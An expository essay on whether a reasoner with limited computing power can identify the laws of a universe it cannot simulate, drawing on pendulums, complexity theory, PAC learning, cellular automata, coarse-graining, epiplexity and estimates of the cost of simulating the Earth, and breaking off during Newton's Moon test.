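# Whether a reasoner with limited computing power can learn the laws of a universe it cannot simulate

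## Finding a law and running it are different tasks

A bounded reasoner is a learner with limited computing time and memory, and usually limited data too. Every person, animal, research institute and computer program is one. Computer scientists, physicists and philosophers have asked how much of a universe such a reasoner can understand from inside it, and in particular whether it can discover the universe's laws. A law here is a rule, usually short, that determines how any state of a system changes. The state from which someone applies the law is called an initial condition. For example, Newton's law of gravitation is the same for every comet, and the position and velocity of Halley's comet at noon today are one initial condition to which it can be applied.

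### The argument from simulation

One argument for a pessimistic answer has two premises:

1. To know a world is to be able to simulate it.
2. Nothing inside a world can simulate all of it, or even one planet in it, atom by atom.

It follows, according to the argument, that no limited reasoner can understand its world in general.

The premise about what fits inside a world rests mostly on size. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain it with two imaginary characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside and can hold in his mind the whole game and every other game it might turn out to be. Emmy is part of the environment she acts on, so she is smaller than it and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it in her head. They call an agent in Emmy's position embedded. Even a computer that tracked every atom of a single planet would itself need an enormous number of atoms.

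The premise that knowing is simulating draws on an everyday test of understanding, which is whether a person can tell you what a machine will do next. Simulation has a more exact meaning. Davis and Marcus, in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning*, define it as calculating a physical system's complete trajectory step by step. A program starts from a detailed description of the initial state, uses the laws to calculate an equally detailed description of the state a moment later, and repeats this until it meets a stopping condition. To run a law is to simulate a system in this sense.

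People also say they know a system when they have identified its law, meaning they have worked out from observations or experiments which law holds, or when they can answer partial questions about it. A partial question asks about some feature of the system, such as an average or a conserved quantity, rather than its full state. The argument holds only if a reasoner must have either all three abilities or none of them.

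### One pendulum

Take a small weight, the bob, hanging on a string one metre long. Someone pulls it ten degrees to the side and lets go.

An experimenter can identify the law by varying one thing at a time. Swapping a wooden bob for a lead one makes almost no difference to the period, the time of one full swing. Shortening the string from one metre to 25 centimetres cuts the period from about two seconds to one, and lengthening it to four metres raises the period to four. So the period grows with the square root of the length. For small swings, the measurements fit the formula T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the length of the string and g, about 9.8 metres per second squared, is the acceleration due to gravity. Filming the bob and measuring its acceleration at different angles gives the law of motion behind the formula: the angular acceleration is −(g/L) sin θ, where θ is the angle from the vertical.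 The same equation applies to pendulums that nobody has built, and on the Moon only the value of g changes. Testing a candidate law requires calculating what it implies for each trial, but the trials can be short and the pendulums simple.

Running a law can go wrong even when the law is right. The simplest procedure, the Euler method, divides time into steps of length Δ. At each step it moves the bob by Δ times its current velocity and changes the velocity by Δ times the current acceleration. Davis and Marcus point out that a pendulum simulated this way swings higher and higher until it goes over the top. The swings grow because each step adds energy, which should stay constant in a frictionless pendulum. For small swings, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + (g/L)Δ². With a step of a hundredth of a second, the one-metre pendulum that started at ten degrees reaches about sixteen degrees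 after ten seconds, or a thousand steps. Steps ten times smaller reduce the error to about half a degree but require ten times as much computation. A better solution is to update the velocity first and use the new value to move the bob, which stops the steady growth.

The law also doesn't settle which description of the pendulum to run. A first-year physics student treats the bob as a point on a circle of fixed radius, which makes the calculation easy and accurate, but the student must already know that the string will stay taut. Davis and Marcus list other things that bobs and strings do: the bob can swing in a horizontal circle or spin on the string's axis, and the string can tangle, unravel or snap. Each calls for a different idealization, and the most realistic model needs more computation and more information about the starting state. Commercial physics engines, the programs that move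 objects in video games, have trouble even with simpler situations. In tests that Davis and Marcus cite, all seven engines predicted that three spheres dropped exactly on top of one another would form a stack. The equations allow that outcome, but in a real room the slightest disturbance would topple the stack.

Partial questions about the pendulum often need neither the trajectory nor a computer. At its lowest point, the bob has fallen a height h of 1.5 centimetres, so conservation of energy gives a speed of √(2gh), or about 0.55 metres per second. Without a push, the bob will never rise above its starting height. It will still be within a metre of the pivot tomorrow if the string neither stretches nor breaks, and reaching that conclusion doesn't even require the law of motion. Davis and Marcus give a similar example of an eel in a closed fish tank. To establish by simulation that the eel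 stays in the tank, a reasoner would have to know how eels swim and then try many kinds of possible motion. The rule that an object in a closed container stays in the container gives the answer immediately.

Some partial questions are hard to answer. Whether a rolling die will come up six is a question about one small feature of its final state, yet there is no evident shortcut to the answer. Davis and Marcus note that predicting the roll is extremely difficult even for someone who has the exact starting conditions, because tiny differences at the start lead to different faces. But the average over many rolls of a fair die is 3.5, which anyone can calculate without simulating a die.

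### What limits a reasoner

A reasoner can run short of time, memory, data or experiments. More data can sometimes make up for poor instruments. A hand-held stopwatch may be wrong by 0.2 seconds, a tenth of a pendulum's two-second period, but timing fifty swings and dividing by fifty reduces the error to 0.004 seconds. Missing experiments are harder to make up for. Someone who can only watch a single pendulum clock behind glass sees one length, one bob and one width of swing, and watching it for a century would not show them how the period depends on the length.

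Computer science grades problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. The most generous standard is computability. A problem is computable if some procedure always finishes with the right answer, however much time and memory it uses. Some problems fail even this standard. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program will eventually stop. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which weighs all computable environments at once, is also uncomputable. Demski and Garrabrant observe that under some assumptions it does reasonably well in every one of those environments.

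A computable problem can still take too long to solve in practice. The usual standard of feasibility is polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the size of the problem. An exponential running time grows like 2ⁿ, so adding one to n doubles it. The table compares n³ with 2ⁿ on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

| n | n³ steps | Time | 2ⁿ steps | Time |
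|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | a millionth of a second | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 50 | 125,000 | about a ten-thousandth of a second | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | a thousandth of a second | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware barely helps when running time grows exponentially. If the running time is n³, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle an n ten times as large in the same time. If it is 2ⁿ, the computer can only add about 10 to n. Still, polynomial running time is only a rough standard for feasibility. A running time of n¹⁰⁰ is polynomial but useless, and even a calculation with modest exponents is out of reach when n is the number of atoms in a planet.

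A large family of problems lies between the clearly feasible and the provably infeasible. Their solutions are easy to check but seem hard to find. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of places, is NP-hard. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts how Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003. Anyone with the map data could add up its length, but proving that no shorter tour exists took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer. NP-hardness did not rule out solving this instance, because it concerns the time needed by a method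 that must work on every instance, and particular instances may be much easier than the worst.

Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve NP-hard problems, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP. As of early December 2026, it remains unproved. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put its probability at 96 per cent in late November. He had lowered his estimate from 97 to 95 per cent a little earlier, after AI systems refuted a stronger conjecture, then raised it by a point when they proved a related algebraic conjecture.

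That stronger conjecture was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and its refutation changes less than one might expect. The hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT, which *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) describes in terms of n on/off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names up to three switches and a position for each, and a setting obeys the rule if at least one of those switches is in the position named. The problem is to decide whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. The obvious method tries all 2ⁿ settings, which for 100 switches is about 10³⁰. The hypothesis was that every method needs time that grows like 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with algorithms whose running time is 2 to a power that grows only like n log log n/√(log n).

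That is less than any fixed fraction of n once n is large enough, though it grows only slightly more slowly than n. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that a slightly weaker hypothesis from 1990 is consistent with the new algorithms and supports many of the same conclusions about which problems are hard. In practice nothing has changed. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that on general 3-SAT even an improved version of Anthropic's method overtakes the best older ones only when there are more than 2 to the power of 8.6 billion switches.

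### Two standards of learning

There are two common standards for having learned a law. Under exact identification, the learner must name the true law. Under the other standard, it only has to predict well on most cases drawn the same way as those it has already seen. Leslie Valiant proposed a precise version of this second standard in 1984, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. "Approximately correct" means that the learner's rule errs on at most a small fraction ε of new cases. "Probably" means that the learner finds such a rule with probability at least 1 − δ, since an unlucky sample can mislead any learner.

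A learner can meet the PAC standard without identifying the law, as the pendulum shows. Suppose a learner has seen only swings of ten degrees or less and settles on the rule that the acceleration is −(g/L)θ, whereas the true law has sin θ in place of θ. For such swings, the rule gives the period correctly to within 0.2 per cent. If a prediction within one per cent counts as correct and all future swings are equally small, the learner meets the PAC standard perfectly. But its rule is not the true law, and for a bob released from ninety degrees, a case the PAC guarantee doesn't cover, the true period is about 18 per cent longer than the rule predicts.

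A short calculation shows how much data the PAC standard requires. Suppose the learner considers a finite number N of candidate laws, the true one among them, and picks any candidate that agrees with all m of its observations. A bad candidate, one that errs on more than a fraction ε of cases, agrees with a single random observation with probability below 1 − ε, and with all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most N bad candidates, so the chance that any of them survives is below N·e^(−εm). To push that chance down to δ, it is enough to have

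m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The number of observations needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate laws. If each law takes 100 bits to write down, there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates. About 7,400 observations are then enough for an error rate of one per cent with 99 per cent confidence.

The formula counts observations but not computing time. Checking one candidate against 7,400 observations may be quick, but there are about 10³⁰ candidates, one for each setting of the hundred switches, and a learner that tries them one by one will never finish. The pendulum doesn't require such a search, because the experimenter can change the length alone, then the bob alone, and settle one part of the law at a time. Other families of laws may not be separable in this way. For this reason, Valiant's full definition also requires the learner to finish in polynomial time.

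The dispute over "general" in "general intelligence" involves a related difference in standards. General intelligence here means the ability to learn and act well across a very wide range of problems with limited time, memory and data. Universal intelligence is the far stronger ability to perform well in every possible world, or at least in every computable one.

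## Cellular automata: a law learned from small patches, a future that must be computed

A cellular automaton is a small artificial universe made of cells in a line or a grid, each holding one of a few values. At every time step, all the cells update at once by the same rule, which determines a cell's new value from its own old value and those of nearby cells. John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam introduced such systems in the 1940s as a possible way to simulate self-reproduction. The rule is the universe's whole law, and because it is a finite table, anyone can count the observations needed to identify it and the calculations needed to run it.

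The simplest family is the elementary cellular automata. Their cells lie in a line and hold 0 or 1, and a cell's new value depends only on itself and its two immediate neighbours. Three cells can form 2³ = 8 different neighbourhoods. A rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of them, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram numbered them by reading the eight outputs as a binary number. In Pioneer Works' *Picture This*, he gives the example of the outputs 00011110, which make 30 in ordinary notation. This is the table for Rule 30:

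| Neighbourhood | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the middle cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

John Conway's Game of Life uses a two-dimensional grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. An observer who doesn't know this summary has to treat the law as a table with one entry for each of the 2⁹ = 512 arrangements of a cell and its eight neighbours.

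### Learning the table

Whenever an observer sees a neighbourhood and the value that its middle cell takes next, one entry of the table is settled. Suppose that the neighbourhoods come at random, with all eight equally likely. Once the observer knows k entries of an elementary rule, the next observation supplies a new one with probability (8 − k)/8, so the average wait for it is 8/(8 − k) observations. The waits add up to

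8/8 + 8/7 + 8/6 + … + 8/1 ≈ 21.7.

It therefore takes an average of about 22 observations to learn the whole rule. For Life, the corresponding sum is 512 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/512), or about 3,490.

This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the grid. A larger grid makes the law quicker to learn, because each step shows more neighbourhoods. A random grid of 300 by 300 cells contains 10,000 neighbourhoods that don't overlap, and the chance that any of Life's 512 is missing from them is less than two in a million, so one step is almost certain to reveal the law. An experimenter who can set the cells needs even fewer of them. For an elementary automaton, a ring of eight cells with the values 00010111 contains each neighbourhood exactly once, so a single step shows the complete rule.

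This is exact identification, the stricter of the two standards of learning. A grid like Life's has 2⁵¹² possible tables, far too many to search, but the observer doesn't need to search them because each observation fills in one entry regardless of the others, much as the experimenter with the pendulum could vary the length without changing the bob.

The count holds only if the observer can see individual cells at successive steps and knows how far a neighbourhood reaches. The observer can learn the reach. If the true neighbourhood were five cells wide, the same three cells would sometimes produce 0 and sometimes 1, and the observer could switch to a table of 32 entries, which takes about 130 random observations to fill. Neighbourhoods must also keep turning up at random, which is a harder condition to meet because an automaton left to itself may stop producing some of them. Rule 110, for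 example, never generates the sequence 01010, so that sequence can appear only in the starting row. Someone who watches a Life grid after every cell has died will see only one entry of the table.

### Running it

In Life, a change in one cell can spread by at most one cell per step in each direction, so the value of a cell after t steps depends on a square of (2t + 1)² starting cells. That is 40,401 cells after a hundred steps and about four million after a thousand. Computing that single value directly takes t(4t² − 1)/3 cell updates. At a billion updates a second, a thousand steps take 1.3 seconds and a million steps take 42 years. The running time is polynomial, growing with the cube of t, while the rule table stays at 512 entries.

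Some rules have a shortcut. Rule 90 sets a cell to 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Over two steps, the cell's original value enters the calculation twice and cancels out, so the result depends only on the cells two places away on either side. The same cancellation happens each time the number of steps doubles. After 1,048,576 (2^20) steps, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the two cells 1,048,576 places away was 1 at the start, so its value can be found by looking up two cells instead of computing about a trillion updates.

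No shortcut of this kind can answer every question about Life or Rule 110, because both are universal, meaning that with a suitable starting pattern they can carry out any computation that a computer can. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that, as a result, no computer of any size can answer certain questions about the long run for every starting pattern. One is whether a pattern will eventually settle into a blank, unchanging state, which is the automaton's version of Turing's question of whether a program will stop. Someone who knows Life's table can still compute what any finite region will look like after any given number of steps.

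Even a proven shortcut may not show what a machine does in the long run. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (October 2026) reported that researchers from Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge had built a system, based on the Gemini language model, that found new rules for 11 Turing machines with six internal states. Each rule describes many steps of a machine at once, and the system proved the rules correct in the proof-checking language Lean 4. It is still unknown whether any of the 11 machines ever stops.

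### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome much faster than going through its steps. In an idealized system of one planet and one star, a formula gives the planet's position after a million orbits without tracing the orbits. Wolfram (2009), in *What Is Ultimately Possible in Physics?*, argues that systems with such shortcuts are special cases. To predict a system's outcome faster than the system reaches it, a predictor has to be computationally more sophisticated than the system. But his Principle of Computational Equivalence holds that even systems with very simple rules can be as sophisticated as any other. If so, people and their computers have no general advantage over the systems they study, and for many of those systems the only way to learn the outcome is to watch or simulate every step.

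Irreducibility concerns running a law and does not make the law harder to identify. Identifying Rule 30, Wolfram's favourite example of apparent randomness, takes 22 observations on average, the same as identifying Rule 0, which turns every cell to 0 in one step.

Nobody has proved that Rule 30 is irreducible. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered prizes for settling three questions about its centre column, the successive values of the middle cell when the automaton starts from a single 1. According to Silicon UK's *stephen wolfram announces 30000 in prizes in rule 30 contest*, the questions are whether the column always remains non-periodic, whether 0 and 1 occur equally often on average, and whether computing the nth cell takes effort that grows at least in proportion to n. Direct simulation needs a number of updates proportional to n², so even a proof of that lower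 bound would not rule out a much faster method.

Recent results have made only limited progress on these problems. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) rules out a centre column that never changes but leaves every longer repeating pattern open. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) uses the first 131,072 cells of the column to show that a machine with a fixed number of internal states would need at least 8,191 of them to compute the nth cell by reading the binary digits of n, lowest first. This is far from showing that no fast method exists.

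At least one partial question about Rule 30 has an easy answer. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) states that if the starting cells are fair coin flips, a cell is 1 with probability exactly one half at every later step. The rule copies the left neighbour's value and flips it if the middle or right cell is 1. So changing the starting cell t places to the left always flips a cell's value at step t, whatever the other starting cells are. Since that starting cell is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so is the cell at step t. The argument doesn't apply to the column that grows from a single 1, because its starting cells aren't random.

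Computational irreducibility is a somewhat loose concept. Israeli and Goldenfeld object that it is not always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of computer. Wolfram also allows irreducible systems some "superficial reducibility", and nobody has defined how much reducibility still counts as superficial. Israeli and Goldenfeld instead used undecidability, which has an exact meaning. Rule 110 was the only elementary rule they knew had been proven undecidable.

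### Do limited observers create simple laws?

If most systems are irreducible, the many simple laws physicists have found need explaining. In *Observer Theory*, Wolfram looks for the explanation in the observers. An observer with limited computing power has to treat an enormous number of different states as the same. A piston in contact with a gas adds up the impacts of countless molecules, and the person reading the gauge learns only the pressure. Because such observers can't trace the molecules, they call the detailed motion random and describe the gas's overall behavior with the laws of fluids. Wolfram extends the idea to space itself, which he takes to be a network of discrete elements. He argues that general relativity, quantum mechanics and the second law of thermodynamics all follow from the fact that observers like us have limited computing power and believe that we persist through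 time.

Wolfram's argument about fluids is more secure than his argument about space, which depends on his own unconfirmed model of physics. He writes only that the laws "seem" derivable from that model. His general argument also has a gap. Limited computing power explains why an observer needs a summary, but a summary is useful for prediction only if it follows a rule of its own, and whether it does depends on the system. Limited observers can also learn more than summaries. Someone who has seen a few thousand neighbourhoods of Life knows the law of the individual cells, even if they could simulate very little of the grid.

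Wolfram's 2009 essay describes a more serious obstacle to finding laws. The observer of Life can see the cells, but physicists may live far above the scale of the universe's basic rule. To test a candidate rule, they would have to calculate its consequences at scales they can observe. If those consequences are irreducible, the calculation may be out of reach, and physicists could fail to recognize the right rule. Wolfram's partial answer is that very simple rules tend to behave in obviously different ways, so a candidate that reproduces a reasonable number of known features is probably the only simple one that does. He also hopes that enough of the rule's behaviour can be calculated by shortcuts that familiar physical laws will show up in it.

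### Larger cells, simpler rules

Israeli and Goldenfeld tested directly whether a summary follows a rule of its own. They tried to coarse-grain each of the 256 elementary automata, that is, to describe it with fewer, larger-scale variables that obey a rule exactly.

They divide the line into blocks of N cells and treat each block as one large cell. Running the original rule for N steps on every possible row of 3N cells gives a table of how the blocks change. This step loses no information. Then they choose a projection, which assigns the same label to several different block values. The attempt succeeds if the labels of three neighbouring blocks always determine the next label of the middle one. Otherwise, they have to try another projection or another N. When it succeeds, coarse-graining and then running the new rule gives the same answer as running the old rule and then coarse-graining.

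Rule 146 is a good example, because its behaviour looks random. It makes a cell 1 if the cell and its two neighbours were 001, 100 or 111. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in threes and labelled a block 1 only if all three cells were 1. The labels obey Rule 128, which makes a cell 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1. This is because a run of three 1s under Rule 146 can come only from a run of five 1s in the step before. Large regions of 1s therefore shrink steadily from the edges. Rule 128 describes this shrinking exactly but omits the irregular patterns between the regions. Altering one of those patterns at the start may have effects that spread through the original automaton without limit in space and time, but the labels stay the same.

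Out of 256 rules, 240 could be coarse-grained, including members of all four of Wolfram's classes, which range from automata that soon settle down to those that look random or produce complicated moving structures. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour-swapped versions. *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld's shorter report of the same project, leaves open whether the cause was a lack of computing power or something deeper. The search does grow fast with block size. There are 254 ways to project blocks of three cells onto two labels without giving them all the same one, 65,534 for blocks of four and more than four billion for blocks of five.

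The number 240 overstates the result because some of the successes are trivial. For example, Rule 110 is universal, but it can be coarse-grained to Rule 0. The projection labels the block 01010 as 1 and every other block of five cells as 0. Rule 110 never generates 01010, so every label is 0 from the first step on. Predicting this is perfectly reliable but tells an observer almost nothing. *Prediction* (2010) cites Rule 110 as an irreducible automaton that becomes relatively simple and predictable at the right scale, which overstates what this example shows.

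A better one is Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik's universal automaton, which has 14 cell values. Its construction leaves some table entries free. When Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these in so that cells keep their old value, they could coarse-grain the automaton to one with four values in which nothing ever changes. The four-valued version tracks three kinds of persistent structure in the original and leaves out everything more complicated. It can't be used to predict the result of a computation inside the automaton, but it correctly predicts where those structures will be, however long the automaton runs.

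Israeli and Goldenfeld also argue that coarse-graining succeeds so often because the tables for large blocks are orderly. Such a table has a huge number of entries, but they all come from repeating one small rule, so it is far more orderly than a random table of the same size. With blocks of two cells, they could coarse-grain about a third of the elementary rules. Only about one in 16 million random tables for cells with four values could be coarse-grained. They conjecture that almost every automaton has a coarse-grained description at a large enough scale. The evidence is numerical, and part of it counts trivial projections like the one for Rule 110, but the trend persisted when they required the two labels to cover equal numbers of cell values.

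The experiments are also relevant to Wolfram's explanation of simple laws. Most of the automata allowed several coarse-grainings, and observers could choose among them according to their interests. But the automaton determined which ones were available, and a projection picked at random would usually produce labels that followed no rule.

### Measuring what a limited learner can extract

Exact coarse-graining is a demanding standard. A learner may settle for approximate patterns and predictions that are probably right, and how much it can find will depend on how much computing it can do. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this by dividing the information in a dataset into structure that a learner with a given amount of computing power can extract and a remainder that looks random to it.

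Let X be random data n bits long, and let T(n) be the time allowed. The candidates are programs P that, within that time, can calculate the probability of any string of n bits and can also generate samples with those probabilities. Each program receives a score in bits:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program. An outcome to which the program gives a probability of 1/8 takes three bits to record, and one that it predicts with certainty takes none. Let P* be the program with the lowest total. Its length, |P*|, is the epiplexity of the data, written S_T(X). The second term for P*, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X).

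For n fair coin flips, the best program is a few lines long and gives every string the same probability, so the epiplexity is tiny and the entropy is about n. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. Data has high epiplexity only if it takes a long program to predict it well in the time allowed. The same definitions apply to a prediction task, such as working out a later row of an automaton from an earlier one, except that the program is given the earlier row.

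Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate the two quantities by training neural networks. A network's loss, the average number of bits it needs per prediction, falls during training. The area between the loss curve and its final level gives a rough estimate of epiplexity. For the automata, they used a more rigorous method, which counts the bits needed to reconstruct a second network that learns from samples generated by the first. Both methods measure what this type of network learns, and a quite different program might do better. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) adds that epiplexity measures the structure available in principle and does not count the resources irreversibly used to learn it in a finite time.

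In their first automaton test, the networks received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Finzi and colleagues calculated the two quantities for 100 million tokens of output, a token being one unit of the network's text. The results differed sharply between three rules that are equally short:

| Rule | Apparent randomness (time-bounded entropy) | Learnable structure (epiplexity) | Training |
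|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | low | low | quickly reached its best level |
| 30 | maximal | almost none | made no progress |
| 54 | medium | high | kept improving slowly |

Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value. Over 48 steps the reversals cancel, so the answer is the starting row moved 48 places to the right. Under Rule 54, recognizable structures move across a regular background and collide, and a network can keep learning about them for a long time.

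Finzi and colleagues describe the output of Rule 30 as intractable to predict with limited computation. That is true of the networks they trained, but a short conventional program would solve the task with 64 × 48 = 3,072 table look-ups, which take an ordinary computer a tiny fraction of a second. A learner who knew that an elementary automaton had produced the data could also identify the rule easily, by running all 256 rules on a single pair of rows and checking which one matched. This would take less than a million look-ups. The networks were not given that information, nor were they ever given two successive rows, which would have shown them the table directly. The test therefore shows that a short law that takes little computation to run can look like pure noise to a learner that sees only its distant consequences and has to predict them without working through the steps in between.

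In another test, Finzi and colleagues ran Rule 30 for only four steps on 32 cells, hid the first h starting cells from the network and had it predict the final row one cell at a time. The networks learned to predict the row perfectly when no cells were hidden. With h cells hidden, 2ʰ starting rows are possible, and the loss settled at h bits, the lowest any predictor could achieve. The computing needed to reach that level grew exponentially with h, which fits a strategy of running all 2ʰ candidates forward and discarding those that conflict with the cells already revealed. The epiplexity also rose, because a network that works backwards to the hidden cells needs more machinery than the program that produced the data. The test covered only zero to five hidden cells, or at most 32 candidates, so the exponential trend comes from a short range.

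### When the weaker observer needs more concepts

Life contains a pattern of five live cells called a glider, which returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. An observer who recognizes a lone glider can tell at once that it will be 1,000 cells further along in 4,000 steps. Direct simulation requires only the rule table and a great deal of computing. To predict a whole grid without simulating it, an observer would have to know many such objects, their speeds and the results of their collisions, all of which takes far longer to write down than the rule of Life.

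Finzi and colleagues base a definition of emergence on this trade. Let Φ be one step of a system with n cells, and Φᵏ be k steps, where k may depend on n. Compare two observers, the weaker of which has a time limit that becomes a vanishing fraction of the stronger one's as n grows. The system is "epiplexity-emergent" if two conditions hold:

1. For predicting Φ(X) from X, the difference between the epiplexities for the two observers stays within fixed bounds, however large n becomes.
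2. For predicting Φᵏ(X) from X, the epiplexity for the weaker observer exceeds that for the stronger one by an amount that grows without limit.

Both observers learn the one-step law equally well. The stronger one can predict the distant future by repeating that law, while the weaker one needs an ever longer list of concepts. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that Life meets their definition of emergence, which is also narrower than what many scientists mean by the word. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, defines an emergent property as one that the parts of a system lack. By that standard gliders are emergent because single cells don't glide, regardless of how much computing an observer can do.

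For evidence that some systems fit the definition, Finzi and colleagues returned to Rule 54, this time with 64 steps. Some networks predicted the final row directly. Others wrote out intermediate rows first, and the useful version wrote out every fourth row, which is close to running the rule step by step. With small computing budgets, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and both the total score and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the direct networks had been learning more and more facts about moving structures and collisions, and that the step-by-step networks had probably found the short rule and were applying it repeatedly. They infer this from the measured code lengths, which show how much the networks had learned but don't identify what they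 had learned.

They regard such a drop as unusual. With natural data, they expect more computing to reveal more structure, at least until the amount of computing is extraordinarily high. A much simpler program might simulate the basic laws of physics directly, but it would probably need more computing than any physical observer could have.

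## The Earth: known laws and a planet too large to compute

Physicists know the laws behind almost everything in daily life on Earth, from falling stones to electric currents and storms, but no computer can apply those laws to the whole planet particle by particle. *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (Vazza, 2025) calculates how far out of reach such a simulation is. The paper is about the simulation hypothesis, the idea that our world is a program running on a computer in another world, but its figures also apply to a reasoner inside the universe who wants to simulate part of it.

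### The cost of simulating the Earth

Vazza starts from two physical limits. The Bekenstein bound gives the most information that a sphere of radius R can hold if it contains a total energy E:

I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. The other limit is the energy needed to erase one bit, which is at least kT ln 2 at temperature T, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Vazza assumes that the computer runs at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the faint radiation that fills space, which keeps the cost low.

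For the Earth, E is the planet's mass multiplied by c². The bound then allows 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits, which Vazza takes as the information needed to describe the planet down to the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. Physicists expect the ordinary notion of distance to break down below that scale. Writing that many bits takes 2.55 × 10⁵² joules, almost half of what a cluster of 330,000 suns would release if all its mass turned into energy, and each time step takes about as much again. For the observable universe, the energy required is about 3 × 10³⁰ times the energy it contains.

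Vazza also considers a simulation of the Earth that needs less computing power because it only has to agree with what people have observed. Neutrinos, particles that can cross the whole planet without hitting anything, determine the finest detail it needs. Detectors have recorded neutrinos with energies of around 10¹⁷ electronvolts, corresponding to a wavelength of 1.2 × 10⁻²³ metres, and Vazza argues that a coarser simulation would contradict those observations. He therefore multiplies the number of bits by the square of the ratio of the Planck length to this wavelength.

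| Simulation | Smallest detail | Information | Energy to write it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits | 8.9 × 10¹⁰¹ J |
| Earth, full resolution | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits | 2.55 × 10⁵² J |
| Earth, low resolution | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ m | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ bits | 4.3 × 10²⁸ J |

The Sun gives off enough energy in two minutes to write the low-resolution Earth once. The obstacle is time. A step can last no longer than light takes to cross the smallest detail, 4.1 × 10⁻³² seconds, so a simulated second takes about 2.4 × 10³¹ steps. Vazza gives the job to the fastest computer that physics seems to allow, a microscopic black hole, which could perform between 8 × 10¹⁵ and 5.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per bit per second, depending on its temperature. One simulated second would then take between 1.3 million and 100 million years. (Vazza prints 14 million years for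 the faster case, but the 4.2 × 10¹³ seconds he calculates come to 1.3 million.)

The full-resolution figure is the most information that any object of the Earth's size and energy could hold. A rough count by atoms gives a much smaller number. The Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms, and recording the position and velocity of each as six 64-bit numbers takes about 4 × 10⁵² bits. This count ignores quantum mechanics, but it is still several hundred thousand times the 10⁴⁷ bits that Anders Sandberg, whom Vazza cites, estimated for a realistic computer the size of Jupiter. The smaller count therefore still supports the premise that nobody can simulate a planet atom by atom from inside the universe.

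The low-resolution estimate depends heavily on how faithful the simulation has to be. If steps of 10⁻²⁰ seconds were short enough, Vazza finds that a simulated second would take at most about 10,000 seconds to compute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate is lower still. *The emergence of the physical world from information processing* (2010) quotes it as fewer than 10³⁶ calculations for all of human history, while one second of Vazza's low-resolution Earth takes about 10⁸² operations on single bits. Bostrom counted mainly the activity of human brains and assumed that the program would simulate the surroundings only where somebody was looking.

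All these figures describe the resources needed to run a simulation from known laws. The people who measured the constants in Vazza's formulas, such as the speed of light and the mass of the Earth, couldn't have simulated a grain of sand.

### Newton's Moon test

Isaac Newton tested his law of gravitation with a few lines of arithmetic. Under that law, the Earth's pull weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the centre as a stone on the ground is. If the force that makes stones fall also holds the Moon in its orbit, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth at

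9.81 / 60² = 0.0027 m/s².

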